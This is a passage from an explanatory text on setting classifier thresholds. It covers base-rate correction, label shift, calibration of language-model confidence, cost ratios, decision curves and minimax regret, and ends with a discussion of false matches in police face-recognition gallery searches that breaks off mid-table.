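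Write π₀ for the base rate in the training data and π for the new one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is real are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If real cases and non-cases each look the same as before, the likelihood ratio does not change. Dividing the new odds by the old odds therefore cancels it, which leaves

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

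Suppose a model trained on data with 50% real cases gives a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. The odds of a real case are 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 99 at a true base rate of 1%. Multiplying 9 by 1/99 gives corrected odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. The table applies the same correction to other probabilities.

| Model's probability (trained on 50% real cases) | At a 10% base rate | At a 1% base rate | At a 0.1% base rate |
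|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

This correction changes only *B* in the logistic formula. For the two bell curves, a base rate of 1% raises *B* from 2 to about 6.6 and lowers the probability for a score of 2 from 88% to 7%.

The correction does not change the order of the cases, so a user can instead leave the probabilities uncorrected and move the threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right cut-off is a true probability of 10%. At a base rate of 1%, that corresponds to 92% on the uncorrected model's scale. A user who flagged everyone the uncorrected model scored above 10% would flag some people whose real chance of disease was about 1 in 900.

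In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker measured how much the correction helps. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of each class and tested them on populations with different base rates. On artificial data with a 10% base rate, correcting for the true rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. On diabetes data with a 20% base rate, it raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3%.

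### Estimating an unknown base rate

Often nobody knows the new base rate, because finding it would mean checking which of the new cases are real. Counting the alerts gives a poor estimate. At a base rate of 1%, a system with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 10.7% of all cases, mostly by mistake. But a user who knows both rates can work backwards:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

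Here that is (0.107 − 0.10)/0.70, or 1%.

The method of Saerens and colleagues uses the model's probabilities instead of its alerts, and needs no labels for the new cases:

1. Take the training base rate as a first guess.
2. Correct the model's probability for every new case, as if the guess were the true base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

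Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases scores 1,000 new cases, giving 180 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 820 a probability of 0.1. The average is 24.4%, which becomes the second estimate of the base rate. Correcting the model's probabilities for that base rate lowers their average to 16.2%, which becomes the third estimate. The next estimates are 13.2%, 11.7% and 11.0%, and they settle at 10%. With that base rate, a case that the model scored at 0.9 has a 50% chance of being positive, and one scored at 0.1 has a chance of about 1%.

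This is a form of expectation-maximization, a method for fitting a statistical model when some data are missing, in this case the true labels. Each round either makes the new scores more probable under the estimated base rate or leaves their probability unchanged.

In the artificial-data experiment, the method estimated a true base rate of 10% as 14.7% on average, while working backwards from the alerts gave 18.1%. Both estimates were too close to the 50% in the training data. Using 14.7% instead of 10% would give a case a probability of 61% when it should get 50%. Accuracy after the correction was still 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true rate. The correction slightly reduced accuracy when the base rate had not changed, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first testing whether it has. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a newer method that consistently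 gave better estimates on two standard image collections.

For the method to work, the model's probabilities must be reasonably accurate for the training population, there must be enough new cases, and cases of each class must look the same as they did in that population.

How many cases are enough depends on how good the system is. Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms*, derived limits on the error of base-rate estimates that work backwards from the alerts. Their limits depend on ρ, the larger of the miss rate and the false positive rate. The overall share of wrong classifications cannot exceed ρ at any base rate, and ρ is smallest at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. At that threshold, an estimate from *n* cases has variance

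$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\pi(1-\pi)+\frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{(1-2\rho)^2}\right]$$

The first term reflects random variation in the number of real cases, and the second reflects the system's mistakes. If both error rates are 10% and the true base rate is 1%, an estimate from 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate. With 100,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.12 points.

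These limits assume that the user knows exactly how scores are distributed in each class, which Patrone and Kearsley acknowledge is not achievable in practice. If the false positive rate is really 11% and the user believes it is 10%, a true base rate of 1% will be estimated as about 2.2%, and collecting more unlabelled cases will not correct the error.

### When cases no longer look the same

The assumption that each class looks the same as before, known as *label shift*, is reasonable when a disease spreads without changing its symptoms. It fails if the real cases in the new population are milder. In the example with two probabilities, 90% of real cases scored 0.9. Suppose only 60% do so in a new hospital, where the base rate is still 10%. The method then estimates a base rate of about 6% and gives low-scoring patients a 0.7% chance of disease, when the true figure is 4.7%.

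The odds correction can be wrong even with the right base rate. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) contrasts label shift with *covariate shift*, in which the mix of people changes but the risk for people with given characteristics does not. Suppose a model correctly gives smokers a 20% risk of a disease and non-smokers a 5% risk. Half the people in the training data smoke, so 12.5% have the disease. In a town where 90% smoke, 18.5% have it. A smoker's risk there is still 20%, but the correction would raise it to 28%. The correction suits diagnosis better than forecasting, so Flores and colleagues distinguish the two. In diagnosis, a disease produces the symptoms that a model measures, whereas in forecasting, present characteristics influence a later outcome.

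Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found large errors when they applied these methods to real groups of texts. They used a classifier to detect 19 values, such as security and concern for others, in news articles and party manifestos, and compared its counts with experts' labels. The method of Saerens and colleagues came within 2% of the total number of value mentions but exaggerated the differences between manifestos and news 3.9-fold on average. The classifier's error rates differed between the two kinds of text. For concern for others, it wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences without the value but only 2.8% of such news sentences. Working backwards from the alerts to estimate how often the value occurred, using the same pair of error rates for both kinds of text, turned a true difference of 10.2 percentage points into 30.4.

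Yeste and Rosso got better results by labelling some documents in each of nine languages and using them to correct the estimates. Thresholds set on the combined sample misjudged a language's total by 16.5% on average. With about 58 labelled documents per language, the error fell to about 4%. A hospital or company that takes over a model from elsewhere is therefore safer labelling a sample of its own cases than relying on unlabelled data alone.

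### Comparing models when the base rate is uncertain

A hospital choosing between two models may know only that a disease affects between 1% and 10% of its patients. Flores and colleagues propose averaging each model's performance over such a range. The user sets the lowest and highest plausible base rates and the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. At each base rate, the method corrects the model's probabilities, applies the cut-off and adds up the value of the correct decisions. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in the logarithm of the odds, so the midpoint between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 is near 1 in 1,000.

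This measure penalizes poor calibration only where it could change a decision. Suppose the cut-off is a 10% probability and the developer trained the model on equal numbers of each class. The cut-off then corresponds to 50% on the model's original scale at a 10% base rate, and to 92% at a 1% base rate. Errors in probabilities below 50% or above 92% do not matter to this hospital unless they move a case across either limit.

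Flores and colleagues tested the approach on predictions of death in hospital. The model's area under the ROC curve was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. A hospital that compared only the areas would have missed the poor calibration. The public dataset has too few African American patients to show whether the pattern holds more widely. The method also assumes the base rate is known once the model is in use, so the difficulties of estimating it remain.

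### Confidence from language models

A language model can provide two kinds of confidence. Its internal confidence is the probability it calculates for an answer, and its stated confidence is a figure it writes in the reply, such as "90% sure". Either can serve as a score, but a user has to check it against known outcomes before treating it as a probability.

A low average calibration error can hide substantial errors at the threshold a user cares about. Yeste and Rosso's classifier combined several versions of DeBERTa, a small language model that they trained further to detect values. Its internal probabilities differed from the observed rates by only 1.2 percentage points on average. But a typical value appears in only about 3% of sentences, and adding up the raw probabilities gave 14% too many mentions, an error that logistic scaling corrected. The errors were larger near the thresholds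 that scored best on a standard benchmark measure, which were between 0.23 and 0.29. Only 18% to 20% of sentences with probabilities in that range expressed the value.

Yeste and Rosso also used Gemma-2-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, to label the sentences directly. When the prompt included examples, the model overcounted value mentions by 86%, or by 61% if a separate step first removed sentences that seemed to express no value. After further training on labelled sentences, it undercounted them by 54%. These figures describe the model's labels, not its confidence, and much larger models may behave differently. But they show that the prompt and training can greatly affect how readily a model answers yes. A user who receives only a yes or no cannot correct this by moving a threshold, so it is better to request a score as well.

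A user can set a threshold on a model's answers by collecting questions typical of the intended use, checking the answers, and comparing the share that are correct with the confidence given. If answers given with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, a company that needs 90% accuracy cannot rely on them and may want the system to decline such questions. If nearly every answer is given with 95% confidence, no threshold on that figure will separate right answers from wrong ones.

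For internal confidence, one common remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores for all possible answers by the same number before converting them to probabilities. Two answers with raw scores of 3 and 0 get probabilities of 95% and 5%. Dividing the scores by 2 changes these to 82% and 18%. The model's preferred answer stays the same, but it no longer passes a 90% threshold.

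The base rate here is the share of the model's answers that are correct, which falls when the questions get harder. Suppose a user calibrates a model on questions where 80% of its answers are right, then applies it to questions where only 40% are. The odds correction turns a confidence of 90% into 60%. Even 60% may be too high, because the correction assumes that wrong answers get high confidence no more often than before. If wrong answers get high confidence more often on the harder questions, the user will need to recalibrate the model on a new sample of checked answers.

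## Setting a threshold when the costs are uncertain

Calculating the best threshold requires a cost ratio, and the people who run a system often cannot agree on one. A surgeon, a patient and an insurer may each put a different figure on an unnecessary operation. Several methods let them choose a threshold without agreeing on a ratio, or at least narrow the choice. Any sensible threshold they choose still implies a cost ratio, because it is the best threshold for some ratio.

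### Working backwards from a threshold

If a system's probabilities are calibrated, someone who acts only at a probability of *t* or more is treating a miss as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

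For a score that is not a probability, the implied ratio is the odds against a real case divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the base rate of 1% makes the odds against a real case 99 to 1, and the likelihood ratio at a threshold of 2.15 is about 10. A user who chooses that threshold is therefore treating a miss as about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

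In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) derive a threshold from costs. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They measure cost as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm.

| | Cancer | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 15 | 5 |
| Do not intervene | 95 | 0 |

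Intervening lowers the cost by 80 if the tumour is cancerous and raises it by 5 if it is benign. A miss is therefore 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The next table applies these costs to 1,000 women, 410 of them with cancer, using the error rates that Wynants and colleagues report for each threshold.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Cancers missed | Unneeded interventions | Deaths and severe harms |
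|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 10% | 9 | 12 | 177 | 80 |
| 20% | 4 | 29 | 118 | 90 |
| 31% | 2.2 | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 50% | 1 | 98 | 59 | 143 |
| Intervene on everyone | – | 0 | 590 | 91 |

The 31% threshold produced the fewest total errors, but a hospital that used it would do more harm than one that ignored the model and intervened on every woman.

The 31% row also shows how working backwards can go wrong. If the model's probabilities had been accurate, the threshold with the fewest errors would have been 50%. It was 31% because the model underestimated risk in this range. About six in ten of the women with a predicted risk between 31% and 50% had cancer. The ratio of 2.2 therefore comes from the model's errors rather than from anyone's values.

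*Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) used implied ratios to compare doctors. For 28 emergency physicians who had judged trauma cases, the middle 90% of ratios ran from 16 to 45, which corresponds to acting at a risk of about 6% and 2% respectively, so the standard applied to a patient depends on who is on duty. The ratios describe what the physicians did, not necessarily what they valued. A doctor with few free beds might require a higher risk before acting than a colleague who fears misses just as much.

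### The cost ratio inside the Youden index

Maximizing the Youden index (*J* = TPR − FPR) at a base rate of 1% amounts, as noted earlier, to treating a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm. To see why, count a false alarm as one unit of cost and a miss as *r* units. The average cost per case is

$$\pi\, r\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

If *r* equals (1 − π)/π, the odds against a real case, the cost becomes (1 − π)(1 − *J*), so the threshold with the highest *J* also has the lowest cost. This value of *r* is only 3 at a base rate of 25%, and at 75% it is one third, which means a false alarm is the worse error.

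In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) quotes Youden's 1950 claim that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". This is true only when the condition is present in half the cases. A doctor who maximizes the index separately for each sex acts as if missed lung cancers matter more in women than in men because fewer women have the disease. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist holding that view.

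Smits accepts that the index can suit a health system. When a disease is rare, a positive screening result may lead only to a doctor's appointment, so a high cost ratio is reasonable. When it is common, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, and false alarms matter more. But the base rate and the right cost ratio would match only by luck, so Smits advises against using the index by default. Many researchers still do, and *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, on an eye disease caused by diabetes, calls this the usual way to choose a threshold, immediately after weighing false alarms explicitly in a different calculation.

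### Net benefit and decision curves

That other calculation was decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It suits people who can agree on a range of cost ratios but not on one figure. For each threshold probability *t* in the range, the analyst calculates the model's *net benefit*:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

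Here *n* is the number of people in the study. The threshold determines both who counts as positive and how much each false positive subtracts, since someone who acts at a risk of 10% regards a false alarm as one ninth as bad as a miss. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this weight to an exchange rate that converts false alarms into the same units as cases found.

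*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested the ADNEX model on 894 women due to have surgery, 434 of whom had cancer. The decision was whether to perform a more extensive operation. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without it. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or 0.44, equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no false alarms.

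That figure means little until it is compared with doing without the model. Giving every woman the extensive operation has a net benefit of 0.43. The small difference between the two figures is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary operations per 100 women. With the model, 296 of the 894 women avoid an unneeded operation, but 20 cancers are missed. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the misses cancel out 180 of the operations avoided, leaving a net reduction of 116.

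A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of thresholds. In a hypothetical example from Vickers and colleagues, one man in ten has aggressive prostate cancer, and a test catches 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. The table gives three points on each curve.

| Threshold | Biopsy men who test positive | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
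| 10% | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

The first two curves cross at about 7%, so anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than about 13 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should skip this test and biopsy everyone. People who put the ratio at 5 and people who put it at 10 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should use the test.

Researchers cannot use the curve to choose a threshold. They sometimes find that a model does best between 30% and 40% and then advise patients to accept treatment at those risks, which Vickers and colleagues call a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". A person's threshold depends on how they weigh the two harms, and the curve shows only whether the model helps someone who already has that threshold. ADNEX beat both default policies at every threshold between 5% and 40%, which is a good reason to use it, but that result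 doesn't determine what a surgeon should do about a woman with a 15% risk.

If two models' curves cross within the disputed range, an analyst can compare the models' average performance over that range. Flores and colleagues, in their critique of common evaluation measures, did this for models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can offer women at high risk a preventive drug, tamoxifen, but different authorities put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of the four models, one that the researchers had adjusted for a 2% threshold scored worst when they averaged over all possible thresholds and best when they averaged only from 1.66% to 3%. The average depends on how much weight the analyst gives each cost ratio in the range, and weighting them equally is also a choice.

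Flores and colleagues also object to averaging net benefit itself across patients, because the usual formula gives every true positive the same value. Two men may agree on the value of surviving prostate cancer but disagree about living with the side effects of treatment. Those side effects also affect men who do have cancer, so the benefit of a correct diagnosis differs between the two men.

### Ceilings on one kind of error

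Many organizations limit the rate of one type of error and then minimize the other. For example, they might allow a false positive rate of at most 1% and catch as many real cases as possible within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it for testing hypotheses. The best way to apply it is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios, as under the cost rule. Both approaches therefore pick a point on the same ROC curve and differ only in how they pick it.

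In the bell-curve example, capping the false positive rate at 1% puts the threshold at 2.33, where the system catches 37% of real cases. Requiring the system to catch at least 90% of real cases puts the threshold at 0.72, where the false positive rate is 24%. Although neither rule includes costs, each implies a cost ratio, which depends on the base rate.

| Base rate | Implied ratio, at most 1% false positives | Implied ratio, at least 90% caught |
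|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 16 |
| 1% | 7 | 170 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,750 |

An agency that applied the same 1% ceiling everywhere would treat a miss as less serious than a false alarm in the first population and as 70 times more serious in the third. The ratio also depends on how good the system is. With a weaker system, whose curves were only 1 apart, the ceiling would imply a ratio of 16 at a base rate of 1%, instead of 7. Van Calster and colleagues similarly criticize demands to find at least 90% of cancers, because such demands can require very different thresholds in different places. They see no basis for them in decision theory.

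A ceiling is practical because an operator can set it without knowing the base rate, and a buyer can check it in advance by running the system on known non-cases. Sometimes the ceiling comes from an outside limit, such as a contract or the number of staff available to follow up alerts, and then the operator is not making a hidden judgement about costs.

More often somebody picks 1% because it sounds small. False alarms then count as harmless until the system reaches the limit, after which no number of extra catches can justify one more. Hardly anyone would defend that as a view about harm. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, object that hypothesis testing in this tradition considers how often errors happen but not how much harm they do. The objection is fair when nobody has worked out the implied ratio. An organization that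 wants a ceiling can answer much of the objection by calculating a table like the one above for its own system and asking whether it would defend the figures.

### Minimax regret

The *regret* of a choice is how much worse it does on average than the best choice the decision-maker could have made knowing the missing facts. The minimax regret rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

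Dominitz and Manski apply minimax regret mainly to uncertainty about the probability of disease. Suppose a treatment always cures a disease but has side effects. On a welfare scale where an untreated patient scores 1 if healthy and 0 if ill, a treated patient scores 0.8, so treatment is worthwhile when the risk of disease is above 20%. Now suppose the doctor knows only that the risk is between 10% and 50%. If the doctor waits and the risk is really 50%, the patient's expected welfare is 0.5 instead of 0.8, a regret of 0.3. If the doctor treats and the risk is really 10%, it is 0.8 instead of 0.9, a regret of 0.1. The doctor therefore minimizes the largest possible regret by treating. For any range like this, the rule is to treat if the midpoint, here 30%, is above the threshold.

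Dominitz and Manski note that their analysis extends to unknown welfare with small changes, and the same idea works for an unknown cost ratio. The table applies it to the two bell curves used earlier, with 10,000 cases and a base rate of 1%, when people agree only that a miss is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm. It gives regret in units of one false alarm.

| Threshold | Regret if the ratio is 10 | Regret if the ratio is 100 |
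|---|---|---|
| 2.15 (best for a ratio of 10) | 0 | 2,580 |
| 1.39 | 370 | 370 |
| 1.0 (best for a ratio of 100) | 1,020 | 0 |

A threshold of 1.39 limits the regret to about 370 for any true cost ratio within the range. That compares well with the regret from guessing one end of the range and being wrong. Someone who believed the ratio was about 45 would choose the same threshold, so the method still implies a particular cost ratio.

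The ratio the method supplies depends heavily on the ends of the range. If one member of a committee insists that a miss could be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 0.5 and false alarms rise from about 810 to about 3,100. The choice of unit also matters. The table holds the harm of a false alarm fixed and varies the harm of a miss. Fixing the harm of a miss instead, with the same range of ratios, gives a threshold of 1.70. The method doesn't determine which harm to hold fixed, so anyone who uses it should at least try both.

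A related method minimizes the largest possible cost instead of the largest regret. In this example, it would give the threshold for a ratio of 100, whatever the lower estimate was, because total costs are always higher when misses are worse. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) proves that, for any list of rival cost tables, the answer depends on only one or two of them, however long the list is.

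### Asking people what the errors cost

All of these methods work better with a narrower range of costs, and the obvious way to narrow it is to ask people what risks they would accept. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting with extremes. Nearly everyone would refuse a biopsy at a 1% risk of aggressive cancer and accept one at 99%. The interviewer then moves the two figures towards each other until the person is no longer sure. The interviewer can also ask how many false alarms the person would accept to find one real case. Someone who answers 16 has a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%.

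The answer to the second question should describe the lowest-risk people still worth flagging, but someone could easily take it to mean the average across everyone flagged. At a threshold of 10%, a doctor accepts nine false alarms per cancer among women whose risk is right at the threshold. Among all the women it flagged at that threshold, ADNEX produced only 0.4 false alarms per cancer. Even operating on every woman in the study would have produced just over one false alarm per cancer.

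Health economists use more formal methods. In a *standard gamble*, a person chooses between living with a side effect for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills. Someone who is indifferent between the two when the chance of success is 90% rates the side effect as a tenth as bad as death. In a *discrete-choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between pairs of options that differ in several ways, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters to them. Dominitz and Manski note that health economists already use such experiments to place states of health on a scale from 0 to 1.

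For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians in several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while a 40% threshold implies that it is only 1.5 times as bad. Wynants and colleagues warn that doctors' judgements tend to differ from patients' views, which they think matter more. The range is therefore useful for testing the model but a weak basis for deciding what a particular woman would want.

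Patients also differ in how much they mind treatment, so using a single threshold for everyone can risk more regret than ignoring predictions. Dominitz and Manski computed an example with four equally large groups, for whom the welfare of being treated was 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If a planner ignored predictions and treated only the two groups that minded treatment least, the largest possible regret was 0.20. With perfectly accurate predictions but one threshold for everyone, it was 0.28. Giving each group its own threshold reduced it to zero. It therefore makes sense, where there is time for a conversation, to give patients the probability and let them apply their own thresholds.

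A patient deciding about a biopsy faces the risks of both errors, so the patient can say how many times worse one is than the other. This doesn't work when the two errors fall on different people. A false fraud alert harms an honest customer, while a missed fraud harms the victim. Asking each of them will give two different ratios, with no obvious way to combine them.

### Harms that may not share a scale

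Even a careful survey works only if people can weigh one harm against the other. In prostate cancer screening, as Flores and colleagues observe, a missed cancer may lead to death, and a false alarm may lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Some people will say that no number of cases of erectile dysfunction is as bad as one death, or that it makes no sense to ask how many would be. Philosophers call such harms *incommensurable*.

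There is a serious argument behind this reaction. Suppose a man cannot say which is worse, one extra death or 50 extra men with erectile dysfunction. If he thought they were equally bad, he would think 49 extra cases were less bad than the death. But he will probably still be unable to choose. So he does not think the original two outcomes are equally bad, and no exact ratio describes what he believes.

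A clinic has to set the threshold somewhere, and any choice will trade some deaths for some cases of dysfunction. The ratio implied by the threshold describes the trade the clinic makes, but it does not show that the clinic, or anyone else, has found the correct ratio.

A better approach is to use a range of ratios between the harms instead of an exact one. Someone who cannot choose between one death and 50 cases of dysfunction may still find it easy to choose between one death and two cases, or between one death and a million. These easier judgments set limits on the ratio, and a decision curve can show whether one policy is best everywhere between those limits. If one is, an exact ratio is unnecessary. If not, the range still rules out the thresholds outside it, and the choice among the remaining ones has to be made on other grounds, such as the patient's consent or a fair procedure.

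Others reply that some harms should be treated as limits, not weighed against benefits. On this view, catching more criminals does not weaken an innocent person's claim not to be arrested. This is a better argument for a ceiling on false positives than the fact that 1% is small. But a ceiling of zero would mean switching off almost any real system, so defenders of the view have to say how much risk of wrongful arrest an innocent person can reasonably be asked to bear. It is hard to see how they could do that without considering what the arrests are meant to prevent.

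## Searching one face against a large gallery

Police often have a photograph of someone they cannot name, such as a thief filmed by a security camera. Face recognition software can compare this photograph, the *probe*, with every image in a *gallery*, such as a collection of custody photographs. Each image added to the gallery may show another stranger who looks like the person in the probe. A threshold that works well for a small gallery can therefore produce a false match in nearly every search of a very large one.

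### From probe to candidate list

The software calculates a similarity score between the probe and each gallery image, then ranks the images from highest to lowest score. The user sets the maximum number of candidates the search may return and the minimum score a candidate may have.

In an example from Grother's talk, the eight highest scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. An investigator who sets no threshold receives all eight images and compares them with the probe image by eye. With a threshold of 3.0, the software returns only the top image and excludes the second, which scored 2.998. Grother calls searching with a threshold "lights out" because the system treats the match as correct without a person reviewing it.

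A search is *mated* if its subject has a photograph in the gallery and *non-mated* if not. The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold. These are the true and false positive rates from earlier sections, except that each case is now a whole search instead of a single pair of faces.

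A search with no threshold always returns somebody, so its FPIR is 100%. If the thief has never been in custody, every face on the list belongs to someone else, and the examiner has to reject them all. The lists can be long. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan wrongly arrested. The software returned 243 candidates, and the examiner picked the one ranked ninth.

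Returning a list can still be the better policy. If an examiner will reject the wrong faces, each one takes only a little time to review, while missing a match may lose the only lead in a serious case. A false positive does much more harm if the next step is an arrest, or if the examiner often picks the wrong face. A threshold is also necessary when there are too many searches for people to review.

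Some systems combine the two modes. In Grother's account of Clearview AI's software, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing because the best score is 43.1. The investigator may then lower the threshold to 42, which produces two leads. An investigator who does this after every empty search is effectively using a threshold of 42, with its false positive rate.

### How false positives grow with the gallery

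The *false match rate*, *f*, is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. A single comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − *f*. A non-mated search of *N* images returns nobody only if all *N* comparisons stay below it. If the comparisons are independent, this happens with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, so

$$\text{FPIR} = 1-(1-f)^N$$

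When *N* times *f* is much smaller than 1, the FPIR is approximately *Nf*, so doubling the gallery doubles the false positives.

Apple gives a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which compares the user's face with the phone owner's. That rate is strict for a single comparison, but the chance of a false match grows with the number of images searched. At the same rate, about one in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in a gallery of 1,000 images would return a false match. This false positive identification rate (FPIR) would be 16% with 180,000 images and nearly 100% with 12 million.

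By the same formula, keeping the FPIR at 0.3% in a gallery of 12 million requires a false match rate of about one in 4 billion.

Most search algorithms make *N* separate comparisons, as the formula assumes, but "a significant minority" do not, according to *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Grother works. Some adjust the highest scores between different people so that the FPIR stays the same whatever the size of the gallery. For these algorithms, a buyer can learn the FPIR only by running searches. The formula also assumes that every pair of strangers is equally likely to match. Because that is often untrue, NIST gives a longer version with a separate false match rate for each pair of demographic groups.

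### What a higher threshold does to misses

To keep the FPIR constant as the gallery grows, users of algorithms that follow the formula must raise the threshold. The scores of true matches do not rise with the threshold, so more of them fall below it.

Suppose scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for pairs of different people and at 8 for pairs of the same person. The table shows the threshold that gives an FPIR of 0.3% at each of three gallery sizes.

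| Images in gallery | False match rate needed | Threshold | Mated searches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 180,000 | 1 in 60 million | 5.5 | 0.7% |
| 12 million | 1 in 4 billion | 6.2 | 3.7% |

The gallery in the last row is 12,000 times as large as the one in the first, but the threshold is only 1.7 standard deviations higher because very high scores between strangers are so rare. Even so, misses increase more than a hundredfold.

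With no threshold, the right person only has to outscore everyone else in the gallery. In this example, that happens in 99.5% of mated searches of 12 million images, but only 96.3% pass the threshold. In about 3% of searches, then, the right person ranks first but scores too low for the system to return the match on its own.

Real searches show the same gap. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* concluded in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranks first but scores too low to be distinguished from a false match, so a human has to judge. Studies reviewed by Argueta and colleagues also found that the highest scores among strangers rise as a gallery grows, while the scores of true matches hardly change.

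NIST publishes results for both modes. The "identification" test sets the threshold to give an FPIR of 0.3%, and the "investigation" test uses no threshold, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page from the software developer Neurotechnology. The best algorithms now make very few errors on good photographs. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that software from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots in early 2023. By March 2025, the Japanese company NEC had the best result in that category, with an error rate of 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its software had come first in every mugshot category, including the one with 12 million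 people.

Poorer photographs are harder to match, though the software has improved on these too. Grother tested ten algorithms on a gallery of 12 million people that included a 2004 portrait of Grother. Searches with later photographs, including one in full profile and one taken 17 years after the portrait, ranked the portrait first with a high score. A few other photographs still failed. One search did not return the portrait among the top 50 candidates, and another ranked it first but with a weak score. The demonstration used only one person's face, so it gives no error rate.

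### A test of the UK police algorithm

The Police National Database, which UK forces share, uses software from Cognitec to search for faces after a crime. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of testing this software for the Home Office.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. The gallery included a custody-style photograph of the volunteer in the 3,513 mated searches but not in the 3,914 non-mated searches.

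With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches and second in two. In the remaining search, it could not process the probe. With a threshold, the results were as follows:

| Threshold | TPIR | Mated searches missed | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
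| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The software almost always found the right person, but at a threshold of 0.90 it discarded 8% of those correct matches. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 2.7%, which corresponds under the formula to about one false match in 6.6 million comparisons.

A force can choose among these thresholds with the average-cost formula from the discussion of the Youden index, using the share of mated searches as the base rate. The next table gives the total cost of 2,000 searches, half of them mated, counting each false positive as one unit.

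| Threshold | Misses | False positives | Cost, errors equally bad | Cost, misses 10 times worse | Cost, misses 100 times worse |
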